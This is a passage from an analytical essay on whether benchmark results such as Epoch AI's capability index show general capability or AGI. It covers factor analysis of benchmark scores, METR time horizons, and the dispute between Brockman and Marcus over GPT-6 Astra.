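Epoch also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. The first component captured about half of it. All its weights were positive, and the largest were similar, ranging from 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest level of FrontierMath. So a single number describes a good deal of what benchmarks measure, which is the idea behind Epoch's index. Epoch AI says the index now combines 41 benchmarks.

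Researchers disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which should cover most of the relevant aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and AI may need a different one.

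A strong general factor is compatible with premise 2, because correlations show whether models that do better on one task also do better on another, not how well they do overall. If three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on exams and 5%, 10% and 15% on open-ended projects, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, even though every model is far better at exams.

Correlations can also arise just because newer models are better at most things. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of T, which depends only on how recent the model is, and a part specific to that test. If the specific parts have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to T and to each other, the correlation between two tests is

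r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + 1)

The variance of T might be 4 among models released over many years, which gives a correlation of 0.8. It might be only 0.25 among models released within a few months, which lowers the correlation to 0.2. In both cases, the two tests are correlated only because newer models do better on both. Epoch acknowledges this problem. Its data on METR's time horizon, for example, run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

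Epoch AI's index also appears to have risen together with METR's time horizon, a measure of sustained autonomy, though this does not show that the two have the same cause. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the horizon would double about every 130 days, close to METR's own estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. This makes it hard to argue that measurements of general benchmark performance and the ability to finish long software tasks diverge, at least where the tasks have clear grading.

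Some of the variation that the general factor does not explain may have separate causes. The largest positive weights in Epoch's second component were on tests of agents, including The Agent Company (0.42), two tests of computer use (0.37 and 0.35) and the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). Two visual tests and the hardest mathematics had negative weights. Epoch called this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

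Epoch considers this slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce, and it may reflect one company's priorities more than a general split between autonomy and other abilities.

Newer models are uneven too. Epoch publishes versions of its index for particular domains. Lee gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The 170 means that Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score, 164, but a higher one in software, 167. (Epoch refits the index as new results come in, which is probably why Mantell and Stewart put Astra at 169 in October.)

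Astra's software score was about five months of progress behind its mathematics score, at a rate of 14 points a year. These differences may not be reliable, because the overall scores of leading models from 2024 and 2025 had 90% confidence intervals about three to five points wide. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also objects that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, and that a tendency to score well on benchmarks isn't the same as capability.

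The breakdown by domain doesn't isolate adaptability or autonomy, because the domains are subjects such as mathematics and software. A separate factor for learning on the job can show up only if enough benchmarks measure it, and few do. Epoch proposes testing models on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual to see whether the results follow the general pattern. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what would be unusual for a model.

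### Brockman and Marcus on GPT-6 Astra

The dispute over how much high scores prove became public on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked about the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes a New Stack report in which Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

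OpenAI's charter is more definite, and the company built GDPval to test the economic half of its definition. But EconoTimes (October 2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, which leaves open whether the model meets the charter's standard. OpenAI presented other benchmark scores and demonstrations, such as formatting a legal contract and laying out a circuit board. These mostly involve set tasks, so anyone who accepts the three premises will deny that they show Astra is AGI.

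Marcus replied the same day. He found Astra impressive but said success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI. He expected trouble with open-ended tasks, which is in effect a forecast based on premise 3. He called his post very tentative. Enthusiasts had tried the model before its release, but sceptics had not, and he complained that little was known about how it worked.

Epoch's tests in October went roughly as Marcus expected. Astra shared the lead on Epoch's own tasks but fell short of the standard for employees. However, it is easy to predict correctly that a system will have many problems, since new employees have them too. Marcus made a firmer challenge by pointing to ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

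Brockman and Marcus may disagree less about what Astra can do than about what AGI requires. Someone who defines AGI by the breadth of a model's skills could accept all of Epoch's findings and still agree with Brockman. Under the charter's definition, the evidence favours Marcus, because the models of late 2026 still need too much supervision on open-ended work to count as highly autonomous across most jobs.

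### Whether critics move the goalposts

Defenders of AI progress often accuse critics of deciding that a test never mattered once a model passes it, then pointing to a harder one. Marcus has faced a version of this charge since GPT-3. The blog Astral Codex Ten noted that developers had quickly fixed most of the flaws he had listed in earlier models. Marcus granted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

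He could be right, but he needs to name a test that a model with the underlying problem would fail. Otherwise, no matter how many flaws were fixed, that would not be evidence against his claim.

In 2025, Marcus counted a weak ARC-AGI-2 score against GPT-5, but in 2026 he didn't accept a near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score as proof that Astra was AGI. These judgments are consistent if passing such tests is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. ARC Prize had taken the same position months before Astra came out.

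If failing a test counts against a model, passing it has to count in the model's favour. Suppose a critic gives a model a 50% chance of being adaptable, and believes that an adaptable model would pass the test 95% of the time and any other model 40% of the time. The critic should lower the estimate to 8% after a failure and raise it to 70% after a pass. A failure can therefore reasonably change the estimate more than a pass, but a critic who stays at 50% after a pass is changing the standard after the model has met it.

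Marcus did give Astra credit, and he had argued for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade before it built them. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he called large language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI and argued that they would probably never deliver the revolution developers had promised. That view is now harder to defend, because if Astra learned to build symbolic models through the usual training of a language model, such training can go further than he expected.

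Test makers answer the charge differently, saying that they build each test to find the next gap. METR says it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in eleven valuable domains, including chip design, law and biology. The best model scores 12%, which the paper cites as a sign that the benchmark is at the frontier.

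This is a good reply to the accusation of bad faith, but it limits what critics can conclude from a low score. Suppose a model can do 950 of 1,000 candidate tasks and the designers keep only the 50 it fails. The model will start at zero on the new benchmark. The benchmark will be useful for tracking progress, but the zero is no evidence that the model lacks a separate capacity. Epoch's work tasks are better evidence because Epoch needed the work done anyway. Another safeguard is to give people the same tasks, but Hong and colleagues note that designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead.

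How long a gap lasts is also informative. AI took about five years to do well on the first ARC puzzles but only six months on ARC-AGI-3. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models also took six months to go from struggling to beat Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A computer can score all of these tests, so these are the gaps that companies should close quickly if premise 3 is right.

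Critics who think that adaptability or autonomy will lag behind task performance should predict results on work that is slow to check, and set the tasks, the pass mark and the human comparison before the next model comes out. Company leaders who announce AGI should set their definition of it in advance too. Marcus and Brundage at least chose their ten tasks almost two years before Astra existed.
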